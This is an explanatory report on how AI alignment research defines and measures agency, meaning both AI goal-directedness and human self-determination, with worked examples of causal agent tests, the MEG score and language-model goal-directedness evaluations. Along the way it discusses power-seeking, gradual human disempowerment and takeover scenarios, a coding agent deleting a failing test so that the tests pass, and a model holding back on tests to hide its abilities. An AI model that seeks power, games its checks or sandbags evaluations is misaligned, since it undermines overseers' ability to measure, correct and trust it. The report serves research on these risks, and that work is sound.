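# Two meanings of agency in AI alignment and whether they can share tools

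## The two meanings and where alignment uses each

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as people intend. They use "agency" to mean either how far an AI system steers the world toward some goal or how far people direct their own lives. They mostly worry when AI systems gain agency in the first sense and when people lose it in the second, but they measure both with overlapping mathematics.

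Either kind of agency can exist entirely without the other. A coding agent, meaning an AI system that writes and runs software on its own, may work on a bug for hours, trying one fix after another and getting around every obstacle, but an engineer chose the task. Somebody who drifts from teaching to carpentry to a job on a ferry, leaving each when it stops appealing, may be running their own life entirely, yet would score poorly on a test of steady goal pursuit. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) draws much the same contrast. The operators of today's AI systems mostly set the end goals, and the systems work out sub-goals and plans, whereas humans also form and revise the end goals themselves.

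This report uses a separate name for each meaning. *Goal-directedness* is the degree to which a system's behaviour centres on bringing about some outcome. *Self-determination* is a person's capacity to form their own goals and shape their life by acting on them. A person can be highly goal-directed but have little self-determination, like a medical student who studies fourteen hours a day because her parents decided when she was twelve that she would become a doctor.

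### Agency as the pursuit of a goal

On the standard conception in philosophy, a being has agency if it can act intentionally (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Agency*). The standard theory adds that an action is intentional when the right mental states, such as desires and beliefs, cause it in the right way.

The standard theory is hard to apply to AI because people disagree about whether a language model has desires at all. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may ascribe mental states wherever doing so helps us predict behaviour. Most defenders of the theory also require inner states that really represent the world. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) avoids the dispute by letting "intention" cover any impetus for action, so that one definition of agency fits both humans and machines.

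Alignment researchers tend to ask a narrower question, whether a system has goals of its own. Designers may select a program for making money on the stock market without the program having any aim of getting rich; it may simply have learned profitable trades. To have a goal in the stronger sense, a system must also be able to consider many possible plans, choose among them by their consequences, stick to the chosen plan and adapt it when circumstances change. All of these abilities come in degrees. The scale of the goal matters too, because a system whose goal covers only the next five minutes has little use for a long plan. Chai and Railton have a similar list of seven capacities, which are goal-directedness, representation, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. They describe a system by its profile across all seven and decline to rank agents on a single scale. They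 count a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room as an agent, though one with low levels of these capacities.

Researchers also differ on how "autonomy" relates to agency. Feng and colleagues separate the two, defining autonomy as the extent to which developers design a system to run without its user's involvement. In their example, a program that can only call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy. A system with many tools that keeps stopping to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Other researchers merge the two. In the experiments of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), greater agency meant greater autonomy, which included the freedom to generate one's own goals. That freedom is close to self-determination, so anyone who reads that an AI system scored high on "agency" needs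 to check which of these properties the experimenters varied.

### Agency as running one's own life

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), a test of how far AI assistants support their users' agency, defines human agency as the capacity to "willfully shape their future by taking action in their environment". The word "willfully" excludes movements such as a spasm caused by Parkinson's disease, an example the paper borrows from work on minimal agency, because no value or norm of the person drives the spasm. The paper also points to social media feeds, which lead people to scroll for longer than they meant to. An observer could predict the scrolling very well from the goal "see more posts", so it would look goal-directed even though the person had lost a little control of their evening.

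Philosophers have tried to say what is missing in such cases. Harry Frankfurt pointed to second-order desires, in which a person wants to have a certain desire and to be moved by it. Michael Bratman pointed to a standing policy about which of one's desires to treat as reasons. On either account, two people may behave identically but differ in self-determination, as when a contented smoker and one who hates the habit buy the same cigarettes on the same days. This matters for measurement because most of alignment researchers' tools take a person's behaviour or available options as input.

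In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) uses political philosophy to draw a related distinction. "Mechanistic" agency is the ability to act in the world given some information, and many AI systems seem to have it. "Volitional" agency means actively making decisions in accordance with one's own internal desires, and Dai thinks AI does not qualify as an agent on that view. Dai treats these as competing views of what agency is. Someone who only wants to measure agency does not have to choose between them, since a person can have one score for goal-directedness and another for self-determination.

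### Opposite worries

The fear is that goal-directed AI will seek power. Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. A system that plans well enough will recognise this. Alexander Turner and colleagues have since proved theorems about when optimal behaviour tends towards seeking power. But the inference from goal-directedness to power-seeking also depends on the system's goals. They must be large enough in scale for extra power to be useful, and their content matters, since a very capable planner whose goal is to remain subordinate to humans might never try to seize power.

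AI systems could also end up with power that they never sought, because people handed it over. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, built the best-known argument for worrying about this. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve human preferences tolerably well. Nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line partly by explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The other part is implicit: the systems run on human labour and thought. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them reasonably content.
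3. As AI replaces human labour and thought, the implicit hold weakens, and the explicit one weakens with it.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another. Economic power shapes culture and politics, and these in turn change the economy, so that a drift in one can speed up a drift in the others.
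6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be effectively irreversible, and count it as an existential catastrophe even if no AI ever attacks anyone.

No step in this process requires an AI that wants power. A company that replaces its accountants with software, or a ministry that lets a model draft its rules, moves the process along even if the software has no real goals. Low goal-directedness scores for every AI system in the world would therefore give little reassurance about this risk.

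*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts "effective human agency" on a scale from 0 to 1 and reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases in which people have lost meaningful influence and permanently lost any realistic means of regaining it. Delegation alone does not meet these conditions, since people routinely delegate while keeping the ability to change the rules. The scale is a conceptual shorthand and does not specify how influence is distributed, so a society in which a thousand people direct everything could still score fairly high.

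*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios, including this one, assume AI progress will continue without interruption. If voters, unions or regulators interrupt it while they still have influence, the later steps never happen. This seems a fair objection to any claim that the process is likely. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the process would be hard to reverse once well under way, because people would have been losing the influence they need to resist it. It therefore matters how early people notice, which is why Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to measure disempowerment.

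Their subject also differs from self-determination as defined above. They write about humanity's influence over large systems, but a person may have no influence over the economy and still choose their own work, friends and beliefs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants, offers one link between the two levels. Before people compete with autonomous AI, they will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If the assistants distort what the humans on these teams value or decide, and the teams still win because they are faster, many individual conversations would together move important work away from human values. As people drop out of that work, they also have fewer ways to express their values through it. This link is plausible but depends on those conditions, and a measure of one level cannot be used as a measure of the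 other.

### How the second meaning became a research target

For years the most familiar phrase was "agent foundations". It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. MIRI released a technical agenda in December 2014 as "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests" (MIRI, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014) and later retitled it *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. The agenda's topics include decision theory, reasoning under logical uncertainty and corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it). In all of these the agent is the machine, and humans appear mainly as the source of the values it should learn.

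The similarly named "agency foundations" dates from May 2023, when Mitelut and colleagues proposed it as a research area in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, with a formal model and simulations in support. The paper criticises intent alignment, the aim of building AI that does what its user intends, because human intentions can change under influence. An assistant that changes what its user wants and then delivers it passes a test of intent alignment at every moment. The paper concludes that researchers may need to treat preserving people's long-term agency as a separate goal and optimise for it explicitly. Mitelut and colleagues restated this position in a 2024 conference paper, *Position: Intent-Aligned AI Systems Must Optimize for Agency Preservation*.

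The new area covered both meanings from the start. *Agency Foundations*, a topic page on the forum LessWrong, includes the agency of humans and of artificial agents, how each exerts control over the world, and how AI may deplete or increase human control. If both meanings are understood as "control over the world", it is natural to use the same tools for both. To explain why an assistant should help its users learn, Sturgeon and colleagues cite two concepts from reinforcement learning (the training of AI systems by reward), both devised for artificial agents. One is empowerment, which concerns how much information an agent's actions give about the states that follow. The other is power, the ability to do well under many different objectives.

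A *borrowed measure* is one built for one meaning of agency and applied to the other. Borrowing is not a mistake in itself, but people may carry over the original interpretation along with the formula. A rising goal-directedness score may be a warning sign in an AI, while in a person it might mean that they have found a vocation or become addicted to slot machines.

### The basic mathematics

Nearly all the measures in use for either meaning rest on a few standard concepts.

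A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of taking each action a in each situation s. When a test fails, a coding agent's policy might assign probability 0.7 to rewriting the function, 0.25 to reading the error log and 0.05 to deleting the test.

A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability: EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o), where o runs over the outcomes. Suppose the coding agent's utility is 1 if no test fails and 0 otherwise. Rewriting the function works 60 per cent of the time, so its expected utility is 0.6. Deleting the only failing test works every time, so its expected utility is 1. An agent that maximised this utility function would always delete the test, whereas the policy above does so one time in twenty. The utility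 function therefore describes what a system would do if it pursued that goal perfectly, which can differ from the actual behaviour its policy describes.

Only some features of a utility function are meaningful. Multiplying every utility by ten and adding three doesn't change any choices. So if a person has a utility of 5 and an AI has a utility of 8, that doesn't show that the AI cares more.

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a model of choices made one after another. It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. It usually also has a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t. For the coding agent, the state is the current code with its test results, and an action is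 an edit. If γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps from now is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. This is a reasonable assumption for a folder of code, but a person's state would have to include memories, habits and moods, most of which modellers leave out. The modeller also specifies the reward, so a standard MDP has no step at which the agent decides what to want.

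*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one variable tells us about another. For an action A and a resulting state S, it is I(A; S) = Σ p(a, s) · log₂[p(a, s) / (p(a) p(s))], summed over all pairs of actions and states. The unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a lift has eight buttons that each reliably lead to a different floor, and a passenger presses all eight equally often, the buttons and the floors share log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the lift goes to the lobby whatever anyone presses, they share none. Unreliable buttons lower the figure. With two buttons, pressed equally often, that each go to the wrong floor 10 per cent of the time, it falls from 1 bit to about 0.53.

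If a passenger always presses 3, the mutual information is zero even in a perfect lift, because the action never varies. *Channel capacity* is the highest mutual information that any pattern of pressing could achieve, which is 3 bits in the eight-button lift. It describes the options the lift offers, regardless of who is in it or where they want to go.

The last tool is a diagram based on a *causal graph*, in which each node is a variable and an arrow from one to another means that changing the first, with the other variables held fixed, can change the second. A *causal influence diagram* is a causal graph in which the modeller marks some variables as decisions and some as utilities. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it chooses. How the agent chooses is determined by a policy, which the diagram doesn't specify. For a news app, the decision could be which story to show,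 with an arrow from the reader's past clicks because the app can see them. Another arrow runs from the story to the reader's opinions, and a third from the opinions to future clicks, which are marked as the utility. In this diagram, the app is the agent and the reader's opinions are part of its environment. A modeller could also mark the reader's choice to open the app as a second decision with its own utility. The diagram would then contain two agents, even though the causal facts were the same.

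## Deciding what counts as the agent

To measure the news app's agency, a modeller first has to decide whether its reader is a second agent or part of the app's environment. Modellers often assume an answer. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed an experiment instead. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. For example, a profit-seeking firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

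### The causal test

The test separates each variable from its mechanism. A variable takes a value on a particular occasion, such as the square where a mouse ends up. Its mechanism is the rule linking it to its causes, such as how often the mouse slips on the way. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy. The experimenter then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose the variables, and find a way to measure and change each one and its mechanism.
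2. Pick a candidate decision. Change one other mechanism and hold the rest fixed, leaving only the candidate's policy free to respond.
3. Make the system aware of the change, by telling it or by letting it learn over many trials.
4. Check whether the policy has changed.
5. Repeat the experiment with the candidate's influence cut off, so that nothing it does makes any difference. A real decision-maker should now stop adapting, because no choice is better than any other.

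Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves as intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. If the mouse chooses right, it can either reach the right-hand square and find the cheese there or slip left and find it there, so its probability of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Choosing left gives 0.30, so the mouse should choose right.

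If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10 per cent of the time, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned this goes left. Left is also better if the cheese placement is unchanged but the ice is so slippery that the mouse moves as intended only 25 per cent of the time. With both changes, right is better again. A mouse that switches sides each time the better choice changes is responding to the consequences of its choice.

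Smaller changes may reveal nothing. If the chance of moving as intended falls from 0.75 to 0.6, right is still better than left, by 0.58 to 0.42, so a sensible mouse keeps the same policy. Failure to adapt is therefore evidence only if some other policy had become better.

The same experiments can identify the goal. If the mouse's position no longer affects its chance of getting cheese, the mouse has no reason to adapt to the ice and stops doing so. This shows that its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese, so the procedure marks the cheese as the utility.

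Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. Two of these are hard to meet with people. Every agent must respond optimally to every change, and the experimenter must be able to impose any rule between a variable and its causes. Imposing any rule may be feasible in a software simulation. For a person, it could mean changing the consequences of their job or savings, so a researcher would usually have to ask them what they would do, or wait for a change such as a new tax law. People also adapt late or misunderstand the change, so someone may fail the test only because they are confused.

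### Which systems pass

A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly blocks the water as well as a plug made for the pipe. But the rock isn't an agent, because it would not have grown if the pipe had been wider.

Suppose someone rewires a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch the heater on when the room is cold, making the room colder, so the thermostat alone fails the test. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes.

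Kenton and colleagues generally count the training process of a reinforcement learning system as an agent, but not the frozen policy it produces. If the effects of the policy's actions changed, retraining would produce a different policy, but the frozen one would not adapt. Excluding the frozen policy may seem odd, since it can do plenty of damage, but they accept this result and conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

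Language models don't fit this pattern well. Their weights are usually fixed after training, but a coding agent may stop using the test command as soon as it reads that the command now deletes files. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the same definition under the name "functional agency" and notes that language models use context to adapt how they process information. A model with fixed weights could therefore meet the definition for changes that a prompt can describe but not for others.

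Humans pass reliably, and are easy to test in one respect, because an experimenter can simply tell them what has changed.

A system needs knowledge to pass for a wide range of changes. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt about regret, the gap between the utility a system gets and the most it could have got in the changed environment. In almost all causal influence diagrams that meet certain conditions, a system that keeps its regret low across all the changes must have an approximate causal model of everything that matters to its utility. The thermostat has no such model, so it succeeds only while the mechanisms around it stay the same.

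### Judging from behaviour alone

An earlier test needs only a recording of what the system did. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation. A "device" explanation gives a rule from inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An "agent" explanation names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes one of the best available steps towards it. If both kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

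P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D),

where G is the probability of the behaviour averaged over the agent explanations, and D is the same for the device explanations. More probable behaviour has a shorter description, so this amounts to asking which kind of explanation compresses the behaviour better.

Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles, the odds were hundreds of millions to one in favour of the device explanation. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of the agent explanation. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, they rose to almost 100,000 to 1. The indirect route produced higher odds partly because it was longer and gave more evidence. The odds therefore measure confidence that something is an agent, not how goal-directed it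 is.

In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned to a different one. The test favored the device explanation until Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals, and then it strongly favored the agent explanation. A test that assumes one fixed goal could likewise classify a person as a device if they drift from teaching to carpentry to ferry work.

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to this test. If a system makes only one left-or-right choice, its behaviour already has the shortest possible description, so there is nothing to compress. The test also depends only on what the system actually does, so it may classify the rock in the pipe as an agent, because the rock does exactly what something trying to block the pipe would do.

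The objection about the rock seems right for a single recording. It would be weaker if the observer had watched the same rock in pipes of many widths, since the rock would fail to block most of them. But that requires running the experiment or waiting for the variation to occur naturally, and researchers studying people often have only a recording.

The two tests also disagree about real systems. AlphaGo's policy network, which proposes moves in the game of Go, simply reacts to the current position. Orseau and colleagues regard it as strongly agent-like, because "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than its long list of weights. It would probably fail the causal test once its weights were frozen, because it would keep playing to win under the old rules if somebody changed them.

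Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether a system's internal states can consistently stand for beliefs updated by Bayes' rule, and whether its actions are optimal given those beliefs and some goal. The beliefs may be false, and how the system came about doesn't matter. This test suits a small program whose states can all be inspected. Nobody can inspect a person that fully, and few people update their beliefs exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

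### Why the answer depends on a frame

All these tests start from choices that the modeller has already made. A *frame* is the modeller's choice of boundary, variables and goals, relative to which something counts as an agent. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no measurement of agency can do without one. They take four conditions for agency from earlier work and argue that each depends on a frame:

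- An agent has a boundary. Niels Bohr's example was a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of the world, depending on what they are doing with it.
- An agent is the source of its own actions. Here Abel and colleagues rely on the causal test, whose result depends on the choice of variables.
- An agent has a goal. But even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. Some further principle has to determine which goals are meaningful.
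- An agent adapts. A policy that gives different actions in different situations looks adaptive if any change of output counts. It looks fixed if only a change in the policy itself counts.

Kenton and colleagues use a thermometer to show how the choice of variables changes what counts as the decision and the utility. A designer draws a blueprint for the thermometer, a factory builds it, and its readings are correct or not. With all three variables in the diagram, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, and the utility if the modeller leaves out only the readings.

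Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and say a formal proof is still to come. I find their argument less persuasive when they call the choice of frame "arbitrary".

Some frames predict behaviour better than others, and Abel and colleagues suggest predictive power as a way to choose between them. Two experimenters who agree on a frame should also get the same result. A score means little without its frame, and scores from different frames may not be comparable. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) avoids one such choice because it doesn't use separate mechanism variables, but its graded score still depends on which variables the modeller includes.

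### A person and an assistant

Suppose a man uses an AI assistant to draft his job application letters. The agent could be the man, the assistant or the two together.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as a function from past events to actions, and an environment as a function from past events to observations. Swapping actions and observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. A modeller can therefore treat either the man or the assistant as the agent, and the other as its environment.

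An experimenter can at least apply the causal test to the man and the assistant one at a time. Suppose employers start to prefer short letters. The experimenter holds the assistant's policy fixed, tells the man about the change, and sees whether he changes his instructions. Then she holds his instructions fixed, tells the assistant, and sees whether its drafts get shorter. Both may well adapt, in which case the diagram contains two decisions.

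The next step is to work out whose decisions they are, which the procedure does by grouping decisions by the utilities they serve. Kenton and colleagues applied it to a model in which a robot helps a human and both have the same utility. It merged the robot and the human into one agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as an error and hope to correct. An assistant that served only a separate goal, such as keeping the man subscribed, would show up as a second agent, but one that fully shared his goal would not. The procedure is therefore least able to pick out the person when the assistant is best aligned with him.

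The pair can sometimes be treated as one agent. Chai and Railton point out that an organised group can be made up of agents and also be an agent itself, as a corporation is. The right boundary depends on the question. Suppose the man used to get interviews from three applications in ten. With the assistant he gets five, but without it he would now get only two. A rival applicant should care about the five, since that is how well the man and the assistant do together, while someone worried about the man's dependence should care about the two he would get alone.

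For self-determination, the boundary should normally go around the person, because the person's capacity to form goals is in question. A blind person's cane also seems to belong inside the boundary, since it does what its owner makes it do, but an AI assistant that a company can alter or withdraw overnight is better treated as part of the environment.

### What passing the test shows about a person

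The causal test identifies both people and AI systems as agents by the same procedure. But it shows only that a system responds to consequences, not that the goal is the system's own.

The medical student whose parents chose her career would pass this test for agency. If the examiners replaced essays with practical tests, she would change how she studied, and the experimenter would correctly mark good results as her utility. A student who had chosen medicine for herself would produce the same diagram. Adding the parents' decision to the variables would help show where the first student's goal came from, but not whether she has since made it her own.

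A person can also fail the test while acting in a fully self-determined way. Suppose a witness refuses to lie in court, whatever the consequences. The experimenter raises the penalty for honesty, then the reward for lying, and her answer stays the same. Over that range of changes, she looks like the rock, even if she has thought harder about this choice than about any other in her life.

A pass is therefore useful evidence that a person or an AI is goal-directed. It is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-determination, at least for a particular decision.

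### Profiles instead of a single score

One response is to measure several capacities separately. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes five:

- goal-directedness, in the sense of seeking out certain states and maintaining them despite disturbances;
- autonomy, or being able to act without someone else starting the process, and to learn instead of relying on built-in knowledge;
- efficacy, or affecting the world without another's help;
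- planning over long periods;
- intentionality, or acting for reasons, which may require being able to reflect on those reasons and endorse or reject them.

On this account, one system has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on all five dimensions and higher on at least one. Most pairs of systems probably won't meet that condition, so a single score would hide important differences between them. Dung gives the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes and so scores very low on efficacy but high on the other four. An average would make them look moderately capable on every dimension, overstating their physical abilities and understating their mental ones.

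Intentionality comes closest to self-determination, because it includes endorsing one's reasons. Chai and Railton don't include this kind of reflection in their seven capacities, but list self-reflection among the further capacities of more sophisticated agents. Anyone using their profile for people would need to add self-reflection, or the two medical students might look the same again.

A profile depends on a frame as much as a single score does, because somebody still has to choose the dimensions and decide what counts as a high score on each. It also doesn't rank two systems when one is better at planning and the other at acting unaided. That seems acceptable, since a regulator worried about power-seeking AI and a researcher worried about dependent users need different parts of the profile.

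### Agency as a social relation

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that agency is a status people give one another, and that it depends on who is answerable for what. They reject measuring agency as a quantity that an individual has. Instead, they describe it along two dimensions, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling and designing one's behaviour and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise or blame, and having rights and duties to act. Only one of the six definitions of agents they examined from 1990s AI research included any form of accountability.

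Timaite and Castelle also think agency can be spread across several parties. A pedestrian, a driver and a person behind the wheel of a self-driving car differ in what they control and what they are responsible for. Timaite and Castelle worry that companies may benefit from calling their products agents, because the label can shift blame from the company to the software.

This is a good reason not to infer responsibility from a causal diagram. If an AI system deletes a customer's records, the fact that it adapts to consequences doesn't settle whether its developer should pay. But the relational view doesn't make the causal question meaningless. People trying to stop a system need to know whether it will find ways around obstacles, and that doesn't depend on whether anyone calls it an agent.

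For people, the view accounts for a loss of self-determination that no test of the individual alone would detect. An adult under legal guardianship may reason well and adapt to every change, yet be unable to sign a lease because the law gives the decision to someone else. But agency can't consist only of recognition. If doctors wrongly believe that a patient with locked-in syndrome is unconscious, nobody treats the patient as an agent, but the patient still has wishes and reasons.

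## Measuring how goal-directed a system or a person is

The causal test gives a yes-or-no answer, but someone comparing two AI models, or following one model through training, needs a number. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues proposed a score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). Following Dennett, they treat a goal as a tool for prediction. MEG measures how much better we predict behaviour by assuming a given goal than by assuming random choice.

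### How MEG works

Knowing that a mouse wants cheese doesn't tell us how good it is at getting cheese. MEG therefore uses a family of predictions, one for each level of success:

1. Choose the decisions to score and a utility function that might explain them.
2. Take each expected utility that some policy could achieve. Find the policy that achieves exactly that much and is otherwise as random as possible (in technical terms, has the highest entropy).
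3. Put all these policies together. They form the *maximum entropy policy set*.
4. Find the policy in the set that best predicts what the system actually does, and compare its predictions with random guessing.

The randomness in step 2 ensures that the predictions rely on the goal and nothing else. As a formula,

MEG_U(π) = max over π* in Π_U of E_π[ Σ_D ( log π*(D | x_D) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, U is the utility function and Π_U is the maximum entropy policy set. The sum runs over the decisions D, where x_D is the information available to the system when it makes the decision and n_D is the number of actions it can choose from. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

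Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, equally often, and moves one way or the other. Its utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. If it heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time, its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The most random policy with an expected utility of 0.6 also heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time, whichever side the cheese is on. This policy assigns a probability of 0.8 to the mouse's move when the mouse heads for the cheese and 0.2 when it doesn't, so the average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. For random guessing, the average is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19 nats, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single two-way choice.

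Predictability raises a MEG score only when it comes from the goal. A mouse that always goes right is perfectly predictable, but it finds the cheese only half the time. The best prediction based on wanting cheese is a coin toss, so the mouse's MEG for cheese is zero.

For longer tasks modelled as MDPs, every policy in the set has the same form. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β·Q), where Q is the utility the action leads to, assuming equally imperfect choices afterwards, and β measures how rational the system is. At β = 0 the system chooses at random, and as β grows the probability that it chooses the best action approaches 1. For the mouse above, β is ln 2. A computer can find β by adjusting it until the predicted policy achieves as much utility as the real one.

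### What changes the score and what doesn't

Rescaling or shifting the utilities leaves MEG the same, as it should. Simpler methods that fix β in advance lack this property. With β fixed at 1, a mouse that always gets the cheese looks more goal-directed if the modeller writes its utilities as ±2 instead of ±1, even though nothing about the mouse has changed.

MEG is also zero for any goal that the system's actions can't affect. If nothing the mouse does changes the weather, every policy does equally well at producing sunshine. The maximum entropy policy set then contains only random choice, so assuming that the mouse wants sunshine doesn't help predict what it does.

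More strangely, reliable failure scores as high as reliable success. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time also gets 0.19, because multiplying the utilities by −1 doesn't change the score either; β just becomes negative. Intuitively, a mouse moving at random would get the cheese half the time, so missing it much more often takes steering. This seems right for AI safety, since an AI that reliably does the opposite of what people want is hardly aimless. For anyone who disagrees, MacDermott and colleagues mention the alternative of making the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance. I'll call this *signed MEG*, and it becomes useful when measuring people.

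The maximum score grows with the number of decisions and the number of options in each. For twenty two-way choices, the maximum is 20 × 0.69, or about 13.9 nats. A chess program may therefore outscore a mouse simply because a game of chess offers more chances to show a purpose. It is safest to compare scores between systems doing the same task.

### When nobody knows the goal

An evaluator may suspect that a news app is trying to change its readers' opinions but not know in which direction. She can then choose a class of utility functions, such as all functions of the readers' opinions, and take the highest MEG for any function in that class.

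The score depends heavily on which class of utility functions the evaluator chooses. If the class includes utility functions over the system's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because its goal could be to do exactly what it does. It would therefore be pointless to score a chatbot's goal-directedness towards its own text. The evaluator has to choose variables further downstream, and if she leaves out the one the system pursues, the score may be far too low.

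MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in a small simulated world where an agent walks past a cliff to reach a goal, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. When they enlarged the goal from one square to two, the known-goal score of the best policy fell from 37.8 to 21.4, because reaching a bigger target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The unknown-goal score fell only from 34.3 to 32.1. The agent still walked to the nearest goal square, so the search could explain its behaviour by the narrower goal of reaching that particular square.

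They also prove that if decisions affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the unknown-goal score is at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. Suppose a medical student's choices affect her parents' approval only through her exam marks. She'll score at least as high for marks as for approval, even if approval is all she cares about. Evaluators of AI can therefore look for signs of a long-term goal in its short-term effects. But a high score doesn't show whether an outcome is what someone ultimately wants or a means of getting it.

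### Unable or unwilling

One mouse may head for the cheese 80 per cent of the time because it has a poor sense of smell, and another because it can't be bothered. Both have a MEG of 0.19. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two cases by measuring ability first. Their score is

(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance possible with the system's abilities − random performance)

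The mouse with the poor nose is doing all it can, so it scores 1. The lazy mouse could have had an expected utility of 1 but got 0.6, so it scores 0.6.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on tasks with three to five virtual blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements had a typical error of 10 per cent, so a careful builder would repeat them. In a separate task, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used its errors in that task to simulate the tower it would have built if it had measured just as carefully when building. Suppose towers made from random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, the simulated towers average 18 cm and the model's real towers average 17.1 cm. The score is the model's real gain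 over random pairs divided by the simulated gain, which is 2.1 / 3 = 0.7.

Other tasks involved splitting the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and building them while some actions went wrong and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia interrupted the work. The main results were:

- Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest.
- Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them.
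- Ability and willingness came apart. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a given arrangement when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan.
- The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks.
- Telling one model to "really go for it" helped, but far from enough to close the gap.

These models are long out of date, so their individual scores are of little use for judging current systems. The more lasting result is that a model can have high ability but low willingness, and that its willingness seems to be a fairly stable trait.

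The method assumes that a model tries its hardest on the small tasks. If it holds back there too, the evaluator will underestimate its abilities and overestimate its goal-directedness. This is a serious weakness when testing an AI that has a reason to hide what it can do. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model whose training rewarded short answers may measure each block only once because it is good at pursuing a different goal, brevity.

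### Looking inside the model

A system may also fail because it is wrong about its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such errors in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave it text maps of grids and asked it to move to a goal square, one step at a time. Its moves were optimal 97 per cent of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 79 per cent of the time on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests the model was responding to the task rather than to quirks of the layout.

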